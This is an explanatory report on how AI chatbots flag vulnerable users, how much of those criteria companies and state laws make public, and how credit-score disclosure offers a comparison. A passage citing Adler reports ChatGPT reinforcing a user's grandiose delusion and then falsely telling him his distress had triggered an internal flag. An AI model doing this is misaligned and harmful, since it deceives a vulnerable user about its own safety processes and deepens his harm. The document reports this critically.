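# Publishing or withholding the criteria AI systems use to flag vulnerable users

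## How AI systems flag vulnerable users, and which criteria could be published

AI chatbots check for signs that a user is suicidal, delusional, underage or unhealthily dependent on the chatbot. A system that finds such signs may restrict its answers, move the conversation to a different model, or pass it to a human reviewer who can alert someone. A flag is a decision to mark a user or conversation that leads to a consequence like these, and the flagging criteria are everything that determines that decision. Companies publish some of these criteria and withhold the rest. Lenders, social media platforms and doctors have argued for longer about how much of their own rules for sorting people should be public.

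Criteria for flagging vulnerable users have to settle, among other things, how to treat messages that are ambiguous on their own. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) describes a half-hour test, conducted that year, of whether ChatGPT would warn a parent about a child in danger. A tester from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a group within the children's advocacy organisation Common Sense Media, posed as a teenager on an account linked to a parent's. The tester wrote of needing to "make a plan to end it and then stick with it", which, taken alone, could be about a relationship or a job. ChatGPT sent no warning to the parent's account.

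OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described how it handles such messages in a series of posts since August 2025. The posts are the company's own account, but they are detailed enough to show how the system would process the tester's sentence.

### From a message to an alert

The message first goes through a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes running small, fast classifiers over material in domains such as self-harm to select what needs closer review. They are tuned for high recall, so they miss little but also flag a good deal of harmless material. Engineers train this kind of classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and it learns whatever patterns separate the two groups. The program does not contain the written policy that guided the labellers. Even if OpenAI published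 that policy in full, it would not show the exact criteria the classifier applies, which are encoded in its numerical weights and are close to the policy but not identical to it.

A second, slower model, which OpenAI calls Safety Reasoner, then reviews what the classifier has flagged. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, and produces a verdict and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Because the policy is an input, staff can rewrite it faster than they could retrain a classifier, and the company often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them afterwards. The written policy is therefore the rule the model applies, though it may not stay in force for long. OpenAI has also released a version of the model that anyone can download and run with their own policy. In some launches, safety reasoning took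 up to 16% of total computing power, so the classifier, which needs less, runs first.

Neither model can reliably interpret "end it" without the surrounding conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with requests that look ordinary unless they are read alongside earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a different chat. To carry context between chats, the company introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes on earlier conversations written by a specially trained model. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note can affect how the system treats a later, innocent request.

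The user then sees a changed answer. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT is trained to acknowledge the person's feelings, withhold instructions for self-harm and point to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. OpenAI publishes its behaviour specification, a written statement of how the AI should respond to users, including flagged ones, as the Model Spec. The model may change too. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whichever model the user had chosen.

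Everything up to this point can happen without a person reading anything. Human reviewers become involved when the next step would bring in someone outside the conversation. OpenAI describes the rule for teenagers in *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its announcement of parental controls. A small trained team reviews the case and, if it finds "signs of acute distress", contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and prefers this to not alerting parents at all.

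Adult ChatGPT users can name a trusted contact, a friend or relative who has agreed to the role. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify this person and encourages the user to contact them directly. Reviewers then examine the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they find a "serious safety concern", the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up, but none of the chat. The feature works only if the user has already set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user could complete sign-up without hearing of it.

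Police become involved mainly when other people are in danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a deeper investigation with "structured criteria" before any referral to police. The company made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that this figure came with no baseline. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

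The quality of human review is hard to judge from outside. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group unable to keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. That is hard to reconcile with a one-hour target, though the two accounts may concern different teams or periods.

The tester's sentence may have failed to trigger an alert for several reasons. The classifier may have scored it too low, Safety Reasoner may have classified it as harmless, or reviewers may have seen it and judged the distress short of acute. The link between the two accounts may also have failed. The wider test makes a single unlucky miss less likely. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, spoke openly of suicide, self-harm and eating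 problems without triggering an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because checking each explanation requires criteria or performance records that only OpenAI holds.

### Seven things "the criteria" can mean

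People who ask a company to publish its criteria may be asking for quite different things. It helps to separate seven.

1. Categories are the conditions the system looks for. OpenAI's include self-harm and suicide, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on AI. Being under 18 is another.
2. Definitions fix what belongs in a category. OpenAI's account of emotional reliance, for instance, turns on exclusive attachment to the model at the cost of relationships, well-being or obligations.
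3. Consequences are what follows a flag, from a helpline number to a text message on a parent's phone.
4. Worked examples show a definition applied to a case. OpenAI has given one of a user who believes, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock.
5. Signals are the features of a person's writing or behaviour that count as evidence: a phrase, a change of tone over an evening, two requests in separate chats that look worrying only together.
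6. Thresholds set how much evidence it takes to raise a flag or to go a step further, such as alerting a relative.
7. Measured error rates record how often the system flags people it should not, and how often it misses people it should flag.

Strictly speaking, only the categories, definitions, signals and thresholds determine which users a system flags. But someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot may care most about what happens after a flag, and a researcher will want to know the error rates before trusting the system.

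OpenAI's internal guides, which it calls taxonomies, cover both the properties of sensitive conversations and what good and bad replies to them look like. The first part is a detection taxonomy, a guide to the kinds of vulnerability and the signs of each, and the second is a behaviour specification. A company could publish either part alone.

Two careful readers could disagree about whether the same chat meets a verbal threshold such as "acute distress" or "serious safety concern." Flagging systems also have numerical thresholds. In August 2025 OpenAI said that some content had got past its blocks because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds in response. A company can therefore change how many people it flags without changing the published wording.

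Users cannot reliably learn how flagging works by asking the chatbot. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT had persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks stopped believing this and wanted to report the episode, ChatGPT assured him that his language of distress had automatically triggered a critical internal flag. Adler counts this among several false promises. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so there was a warning sign, but not the one ChatGPT had described to him. In a milder case, when NPR reporters asked ChatGPT about Trusted Contact, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app.

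### What OpenAI's figures count

The best-known numbers on vulnerable users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. It gives three estimates for the users active in a given week, and the wording of each matters:

- about 0.07% show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania;
- about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent;
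- about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The groups overlap, since one person can show signs of more than one risk. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported the figures against a base of more than 800 million weekly users. The first estimate therefore comes to at least 560,000 people, and each of the others to at least 1.2 million.

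Small changes in definition change these totals a lot. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit indicators, while the corresponding figure for messages, 0.05%, also counts implicit ones. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as it refines its taxonomies and measurements. The qualifiers also get lost when the figures are repeated. Platformer's summary says that the users with "potential" planning or intent "express suicidal intent".

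The same post reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies to serious mental health situations and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. (Two people choosing at random between two equally likely options would agree half the time.) This figure measures agreement about replies, not about whether a given user is suicidal or delusional, which is what a flagging system has to determine. Two psychiatrists might be equally worried about a user and still disagree about the best thing to say.

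The scores in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models, have the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives GPT-5.1 Instant a score of 0.883 on mental health conversations, meaning that about 88% of its replies to deliberately hard cases stayed within policy. A model could score 1.0 on this test even if the separate system that alerts parents missed every teenager in danger. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists how often that system fails to send a needed alert among the things the public does not know.

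### False positives when a condition is rare

Error rates matter so much here because the conditions are rare. Three measures are needed. Sensitivity, another word for recall, is the share of people in the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people not in the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on the other two and on how common the condition is:

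$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the proportion of people in the condition.

If OpenAI's 0.15% figure were the true share of users at risk of suicide, 1.2 million of 800 million users would be at risk. A hypothetical system with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, rates invented for illustration, would flag 1.08 million of them and miss 120,000. It would also flag 1% of the users who are not at risk, or about 8 million people. Its precision would be about 12%, meaning that roughly seven in eight flags would be false positives.

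Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts false positives to about 800,000 and lifts precision to about 57%. Raising sensitivity instead, from 90% to 99%, finds another 108,000 people at risk but lifts precision only to about 13%. When nearly everyone is healthy, precision depends mostly on how often the system wrongly flags healthy people. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote, noting that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

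This is also a reason to build the system in stages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second check keeps 90% of the correct flags from the first example and removes 95% of the false ones. About 972,000 correct flags and 400,000 false ones remain, so precision rises from 12% to about 71%. However, the system now misses 228,000 people at risk instead of 120,000. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on what the system does after flagging someone. Showing a helpline number needlessly does very little harm, but messaging a parent needlessly can do real damage, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for the message.

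All of these systems could use the same published definition, "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", even though most flags are wrong in one system and right in another. A reader who sees the definition without error rates learns what the company is looking for but very little about who gets flagged.

Supporters of publication argue that outsiders can correct only the criteria they can see. A clinician could object to a bad definition, a novelist could contest a review triggered by a murder scene, and a researcher could count the cases the system missed. Opponents worry that users would learn what triggers a flag and change what they write while their condition stays the same, so the system fails to detect the people it is meant to find. They also worry that parties and governments would fight over a published line between a delusion and an unusual belief, and may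 push to move it for reasons unrelated to evidence of harm.

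## What AI companies disclose now and what the law requires

AI companies publish a fair amount about how they flag vulnerable users, mostly about the conditions they look for and what happens after they flag someone. They publish much less about the signals and numerical thresholds they use, or how often their systems are wrong. Some American states have begun to require publication, but the main duty is to post the "details" of a procedure, and companies have interpreted that word very differently.

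The table compares three companies. The OpenAI column draws on the company's posts and help pages about distress. The column for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, draws on its published suicide and self-harm protocol. The Meta column draws on the company's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), which announced alerts to the parents of teenagers who talk to Meta AI.

| Part of the criteria | OpenAI | Anthropic's protocol | Meta's announcement |
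|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, being under 18 | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Definitions | Summaries | General description, which includes fiction and worry about someone else | "A clear reference" to hurting oneself, even a subtle one |
| Consequences | Step by step, with a sample notice | A banner with helplines | An alert to the parent after human review |
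| Worked examples | A few conversations | None | None |
| Signals | Mentioned in general terms | None | "Developed with experts", not listed |
| Thresholds | Verbal, such as "serious safety concern" | None | Verbal, with ambiguous cases leading to an alert |
| Error rates | Scores for replies, not for flags | None | None |

### What OpenAI describes and what it releases

OpenAI described its mental health taxonomy in an October 2025 post but did not reproduce it. According to the post, the taxonomy covers psychosis and mania along with milder signs, such as isolated delusions. The company began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and very intense. It left the most acute depression to its existing work on suicide. A psychiatrist can comment on those priorities but cannot check where OpenAI separates an isolated delusion from an eccentric opinion, because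 the post does not define the term.

The missing text also makes OpenAI's test results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on mental health conversations rose from 0.273 for the August model to 0.926 for the October one, and the score on emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. A language model graded the replies against OpenAI's policies, which the addendum does not include. OpenAI also built the tests from cases its existing models were handling badly, which helps explain the low starting scores. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

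In October 2025 OpenAI also revised its public Model Spec to state explicitly that the model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. Anyone can compare a bad reply with this text, but it is harder to argue that a particular remark should have counted as an indirect signal, because OpenAI's summary of the change doesn't list any such signals.

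The company came closer to releasing working criteria in March 2026. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, the downloadable version of Safety Reasoner. A developer who uses one of these prompts is running the published text as the rule. The six policies cover:

- graphic violence;
- graphic sexual content;
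- harmful body ideals and behaviours;
- dangerous activities and challenges;
- romantic or violent roleplay;
- age-restricted goods and services.

OpenAI published its six policies as open source and invited others to improve them, while stating that they "do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies". A developer can study and correct them without learning how ChatGPT itself treats a teenager's message. None of their titles mentions suicide, delusion or dependence on a chatbot. Everyone.ai, an outside organisation that advised on the policies, later wrote its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance.

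OpenAI is most open about what happens after a user is flagged. Its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* shows a sample of the notice that a friend or relative would receive. OpenAI also promises there that ChatGPT will warn the user whenever it sends a conversation for human review under this feature, and that nobody will contact the friend or relative without that warning. Users therefore learn that they have been flagged when it happens, without OpenAI having to publish what triggered the flag.

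The threshold is vaguer, and OpenAI describes it in two different ways. The help page refers to users who talk about suicide in a way that signals a serious safety concern, while the announcement of the feature refers to users who discuss harming themselves. Clinicians distinguish between the two. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains that non-suicidal self-injury is defined by the absence of suicidal intent, although the two often occur in the same people. Someone who cuts themselves to relieve distress, with no wish to die, could not tell from OpenAI's pages whether mentioning it might lead to a message to their contact.

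Some of OpenAI's numerical scores have become public through a lawsuit against the company by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. According to court documents summarised in My Privacy Blog's *OpenAI's Crisis Response*, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The other 196 flags were at 50% or below, so the system was recording messages at fairly low scores. These figures are second-hand and come from a dispute in which OpenAI is the defendant. They also don't show what score, if any, would have led to human review.

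### Other companies' disclosures

Anthropic's protocol broadly defines what its detector looks for. The detector responds to people who express suicidal thoughts, want advice on helping someone else, or are working with fiction in which suicide is a significant theme. A novelist may therefore see the helpline banner on Claude even when the detector is working as intended. The inconvenience is small, since the banner only points to crisis services, which Anthropic provides through its partner ThroughLine. Anthropic has separate internal procedures for reports from users and third parties. It says these draw on "evidence-based methods" for judging how specific and imminent a risk is, but does not name the methods.

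Anthropic also publishes a behaviour specification, which it calls a constitution. Its test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is a reasonable principle for a model deciding how to answer, but it would need a good deal more to serve as a flagging criterion, because two users could send the same messages every night and differ in what they would endorse.

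Meta does not list its signals, but it is clearer than OpenAI about doubtful cases. A dedicated AI system flags worrying conversations, and a person reviews each one. If the teenager's intent is still ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tester typed a similarly ambiguous sentence into ChatGPT, about making "a plan to end it". Under Meta's stated rule, a reviewer who could not decide what it meant should send the alert. The rule helps only if the AI system has first flagged the conversation, using criteria that Meta does not list.

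An older Meta alert notifies supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms "within a short space of time". Parents know what kind of behaviour triggers the alert, but not which terms count, how many searches it takes or over how many minutes. Meta also reports making more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year over posts on Facebook and Instagram, but not how many of those people turned out to be in danger.

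In August 2025, a leak exposed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, including examples of how they could talk to children. PC Gamer's *Meta to take extra precautions to stop AI chatbots talking to kids* quotes Meta's response that the examples "were and are erroneous" and that it had removed them. The examples had stayed in the document until outsiders read it. The case is only an indirect precedent, because the rules governed the chatbots' behaviour, not which users to flag.

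Google and Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters, publish content rules. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out instructions for suicide and self-harm. Character.AI's community guidelines, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, prohibit users from promoting, glorifying or encouraging self-harm, eating disorders or suicide. Neither company explains in these rules how it would recognise a user in danger.

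Such content rules can be very specific. JanitorAI, another role-play chatbot site, names "unalive" and "jump" in its *Suicide And Self-harm* rules among the things users must not tell one another to do. Users can obey that list, but a list of phrases that suggest suicidal thinking would only show them how the system works or how to avoid it.

At Character.AI, the more consequential flag may be the one for age, because the company decided in late 2025 to bar under-18s from its chatbots. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported a bioethics professor's warning that teenagers who lost an AI companion too abruptly might be at risk of self-harm. Even a correct flag can therefore hurt the person it is meant to protect, so outsiders have reason to examine what happens to flagged users as well as how the company tests for age.

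Companies have sometimes published the complete criteria they use in research. OpenAI released the prompts for classifiers that it used to study emotional use of ChatGPT, including signs of loneliness and dependence. Anthropic did the same for classifiers that look for conversations in which Claude may be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Researchers can run these prompts on other conversations and dispute the results. But the prompts are meant to measure how people use a chatbot across a large sample, and the live systems may use different definitions and thresholds. Wrongly labeling one conversation in a hundred may be acceptable when measuring trends, but it would be serious in a system that texts parents.

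### Reasons for withholding and demands for more

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not explain in their documents on distress why the signals are missing. Saltz and Leibowicz, who consulted people at the leading AI companies and elsewhere, offer the explanation that each company is developing its own approach largely in isolation, and that legal sensitivity and competition limit what they share. These concerns call for different remedies than the worry that users will evade detection. For example, legal protection might lead a company that fears lawsuits to share its definitions, but a company that fears evasion would still want to keep its signals from users.

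Some sharing happens in private. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people, including staff from the leading companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal crises, to a two-day workshop at OpenAI's offices in New York. Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to a person or organisation without consent. Saltz and Leibowicz want the field to move towards shared standards, with clear rubrics for judging systems and a catalogue of open questions.

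Others have asked mainly for measurements. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed Allan Brooks's conversations, argued in The New York Times in October 2025 that OpenAI should prove its safety claims and regularly report its mental health figures. Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. OpenAI could meet both requests without revealing the signals it uses to flag users. But the requests depend on stable definitions, and OpenAI is still refining its own. Outsiders would need at least the definitions and a note of each revision to tell a real improvement from a change in how cases are counted.

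### California's duty to publish "details"

Several of these protocols are online because of California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and they must publish "details on the protocol" on their websites.

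The act does not say how much detail is enough. Three published protocols show the range:

- Anthropic's runs to several pages and describes the kinds of conversation that trigger the banner, though no signals or thresholds.
- Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for the chatbot Pi, is a single page. It lists responses that follow "if self-harm, suicidal ideation, or suicide-related content is detected" and does not describe the detection.
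- Matchwell's *Safety Protocols* (2025), from a small company that offers "digital twins", covers the subject in a few short bullet points. If the system detects self-harm signals, it blocks the reply and shows crisis numbers.

Even the shortest of these disclosures gives critics a specific practice to criticize. Matchwell blocks replies, Pi may pause the conversation for a while, and Anthropic designed Claude to remain supportive. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis and may itself be harmful. A clinician who agrees can now object to Matchwell's approach by name, but could not object to how any of the three decides who is in crisis.

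From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and the protocols that stop the chatbot from producing material about suicide. The office must post "data" from the reports. A written account of a detection method may not count as data, so the office could hold more than it publishes. The act also limits each report to the listed items, so an operator that wanted to disclose its error rates would have to do so elsewhere.

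A count of referrals is a poor substitute for error rates. Take the invented system from the previous section, which has 90% sensitivity and serves 800 million users, 1.2 million of them at risk. With 99% specificity, it flags about 9.1 million people. With 99.9% specificity, it flags about 1.9 million. Both versions find the same 1.08 million people at risk. If every flag produced a referral, the better version would report almost 80% fewer referrals, and a regulator with no other information might conclude that the company had reduced its efforts. Comparisons between companies can also mislead, because companies may count different things. If Anthropic counts every banner, its total will include novelists and worried friends, whom another company may leave out.

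The California Department of Public Health nevertheless plans to use the reports to understand the scope of suicide-related issues on these platforms and to recommend policy. An earlier version of the bill would have given the department more information. According to a California Legislature analysis of that version, operators would have tracked how often users or chatbots raised suicidal thoughts, independent auditors would have examined the systems regularly, and operators would have published summaries of the audits. The final act contains none of these requirements, but it does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

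### Audits under Adam's Law

California brought audits back in September 2026, for children only, with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The law takes effect in January 2027, and most of its duties begin that July. Eichen and Leong explain that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) leaves the duty to publish "details" unchanged and adds a requirement for a public child safety policy. An operator that admits children must give a "high-level description" of how it identifies users likely to be children, what it does when it finds one, and how it responds to signs of harm.

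The law also states one threshold for action, a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. An operator that determines such a threat exists must notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. It need not notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. Operators must also tell children with linked accounts in advance, in age-appropriate language, that a parent may be told about signs of risk. The law lets each operator choose how to determine that a threat is credible and imminent.

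Auditors will see much more than the public. An operator must have an independent auditor check its compliance by January 2029, or before launch if it launches later, and must repeat the audit every two years. The auditor gets access to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, but the operator may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The audit report must document how the operator tested whether its protections work. The public gets a high-level summary on the operator's website, and the state's attorney general gets a fuller one. The attorney general can also obtain the report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

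The legislature found that this confidentiality is needed to protect companies' proprietary information. It did not cite evasion by users in that finding, although the law lets operators restrict an auditor's handling of documents on grounds that include public safety. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so a service like Matchwell could go for years without an outside audit or a description of its detection method.

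### Other states and the European Union

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to take reasonable measures to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's later act added the reporting requirements.

Many other states have at least proposed chatbot laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills across 37 states. Much of the new law is not yet in force. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Tennessee's statute took effect in July 2026 but only prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Nebraska's broader safety and transparency law takes effect in July 2027.

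Oregon's and Washington's laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are more directly relevant to flagging criteria. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares them with SB 243. Both states require operators to publish the details of their protocols and the number of crisis referrals. Washington requires those details to include the safeguards used to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so an operator there would have trouble defending a page that lists only responses. Its law also extends detection to eating disorders, and Gluck expects operators to struggle to tell harmful remarks about food from ordinary talk about health. Oregon requires "evidence-based methods" for detection and Washington accepts "reasonable" ones, but neither term specifies which signals an operator should use.

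The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which regulates therapists, analysed a state bill that would have made a chatbot pause after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. The count and the period would have been public, but the bill left operators to set policies for detecting a credible crisis expression. Two chatbots could therefore apply the same threshold and pause for very different users.

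Companies whose products fall outside the definition of a companion chatbot don't have to publish anything under these laws. Oregon's definition is narrower than California's. It covers systems that retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue, which could leave out some general-purpose assistants. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Google has taken part in drafting state rules while seeking exemptions.

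In the European Union, the AI Act requires those who deploy an emotion recognition system to tell people that it is operating. The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude inferences from the content of written text. The duty could therefore cover a chatbot that detects distress in the sound of a user's voice, but not one that detects it in a transcript of the same words. Even where the duty applies, deployers have to disclose only that the system is in use, not the signals or thresholds it relies on.

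## Credit scoring: reasons for the person, not the formula

Since the 1970s, American credit law has focused on what a lender tells the individual applicant, whereas the chatbot laws described above mostly cover what a company tells the public. A lender can keep its scoring formula secret, but a rejected applicant has a right to know the main reasons and can use them to find and correct a mistake.

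### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. Under the act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must also give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that, under the regulation, a lender can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

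The official commentary on these notices, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and is more exact:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender must name a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
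- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If a single fact led to automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, the lender must name that fact.

An applicant who reads "length of residence" therefore learns one signal that counted against them, but not its weight or the threshold they missed.

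The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the reports and scores that lenders buy from credit bureaus, companies that collect people's payment histories. A lender that relies on such a report to refuse someone must tell them so and disclose the score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them). The lender must still give the reasons ECOA requires, because the factors that lowered the score may not be the reasons it refused the applicant.

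Reasons are useful largely because the applicant can check them against a record. At a September 2000 congressional hearing, *H.R. 2856—Fair Credit Full Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000), the mortgage broker Alexander Arader said that more than 30% of his clients had scores that differed by over 100 points from one bureau to another. He described one client with a score of 550, which he believed was so low largely because a former college friend had filed a $100 judgment over disputed concert tickets. Someone who learns that a court judgment counted against them can look it up and dispute it.

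Applicants can't tell from the notice whether the formula gives such judgments too much weight. Regulators are better placed to examine that. Fortney (2010) directed credit enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the 1980s. In *Keeping Score on Credit Scores*, Fortney recalls that scoring made the work much easier because staff could examine the criteria lenders actually applied instead of inferring them from general guidelines.

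Newer scoring models can be too complex for a lender to identify the reasons for a refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that such a lender must still give specific reasons. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against simply choosing the nearest reason on a sample form. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. However, they only interpreted a statute and a regulation, which remained in force. The bureau proposed changes to Regulation B in November 2025, but these concerned discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the reasons in a refusal notice.

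### How borrowers came to see their scores

Fair, Isaac & Company, which created the widely used FICO score, originally resisted giving reasons. Fortney, who worked on credit cards for the retailer JC Penney in the late 1970s, recalls Fair, Isaac arguing that the score itself was the only accurate reason for a refusal. The argument has some logic, since a score combines many factors and often no single one is decisive. Congress and Federal Reserve staff were not persuaded.

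Borrowers still could not see their credit scores. In February 2000 E-Loan, an online lender, began showing people their scores for free, and 25,000 looked in the first four weeks. The service ended on 7 April. The Los Angeles Times' *Credit Scores as Important as Ever but Harder to Get* (2000) reports that Fair Isaac, which objected that a score means little outside a particular lending decision, had enforced clauses in its contracts with the credit bureaus that supplied the scores.

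Fair Isaac made the same case to a California legislator that May, in a letter reprinted as American Banker's *Full text of letter from Fair, Isaac & Co* (2000). The company warned of confusion and frustration among consumers and did not mention gaming. But E-Loan's chief executive, Chris Larsen, told the U.S. House hearing that the credit industry often argued that people would "game the system" once they knew what went into their scores. Larsen thought this was why they should know, since the point was to let them improve their finances.

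Secrecy had already led some borrowers to damage their own credit. The Los Angeles Times columnist had heard from readers who closed several credit card accounts at once to raise their scores. Closing accounts often lowers a score, because any remaining balance then uses a larger share of the person's available credit.

Fair Isaac yielded to demands for disclosure in stages. California's Senate passed a disclosure bill by 32 votes to 1 on 25 May 2000, according to *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005*. In June the company published all the factors in the FICO score and the relative weight of each category, though not the formula. It said it was making the score "transparent to everyone", but in September Larsen testified that it was still refusing to let E-Loan show people their scores. California's law took effect in July 2001 and gave people seeking a home loan a right to disclosure.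 Consumer Reports' *New Law Will Help Consumers Better Understand How Their Credit Score Affects* (2001) describes this right as the only one of its kind in the country. In 2003 Congress created a national right by amending the FCRA to make credit bureaus provide scores on request, according to the FTC's *Fair and Reasonable Fee for Credit Score Disclosure* (2004).

The score people could get was not always the one lenders used. E-Loan resumed offering scores about a year after the shutdown, but they were another firm's approximation of the FICO score, as American Banker's *E-Loan Offers Free Credit Scores as Sub for Fair, Isaac* reported. FICO's *Free scores in financial reform act* welcomed a 2010 reform that put the score the lender had used into the refusal notice. FICO had a commercial interest in this, because rivals were selling consumers other scores, but a borrower can indeed do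 little with an explanation of a score that the lender didn't use.

At the 2000 hearing, Peggy Twohig of the FTC pointed out that borrowers who accepted a loan at a higher price had no right to learn that their credit score had raised it. Since January 2011, according to FICO (2011), lenders have had to notify borrowers when a credit report or score leads to less favourable terms.

### Whether borrowers gamed the score

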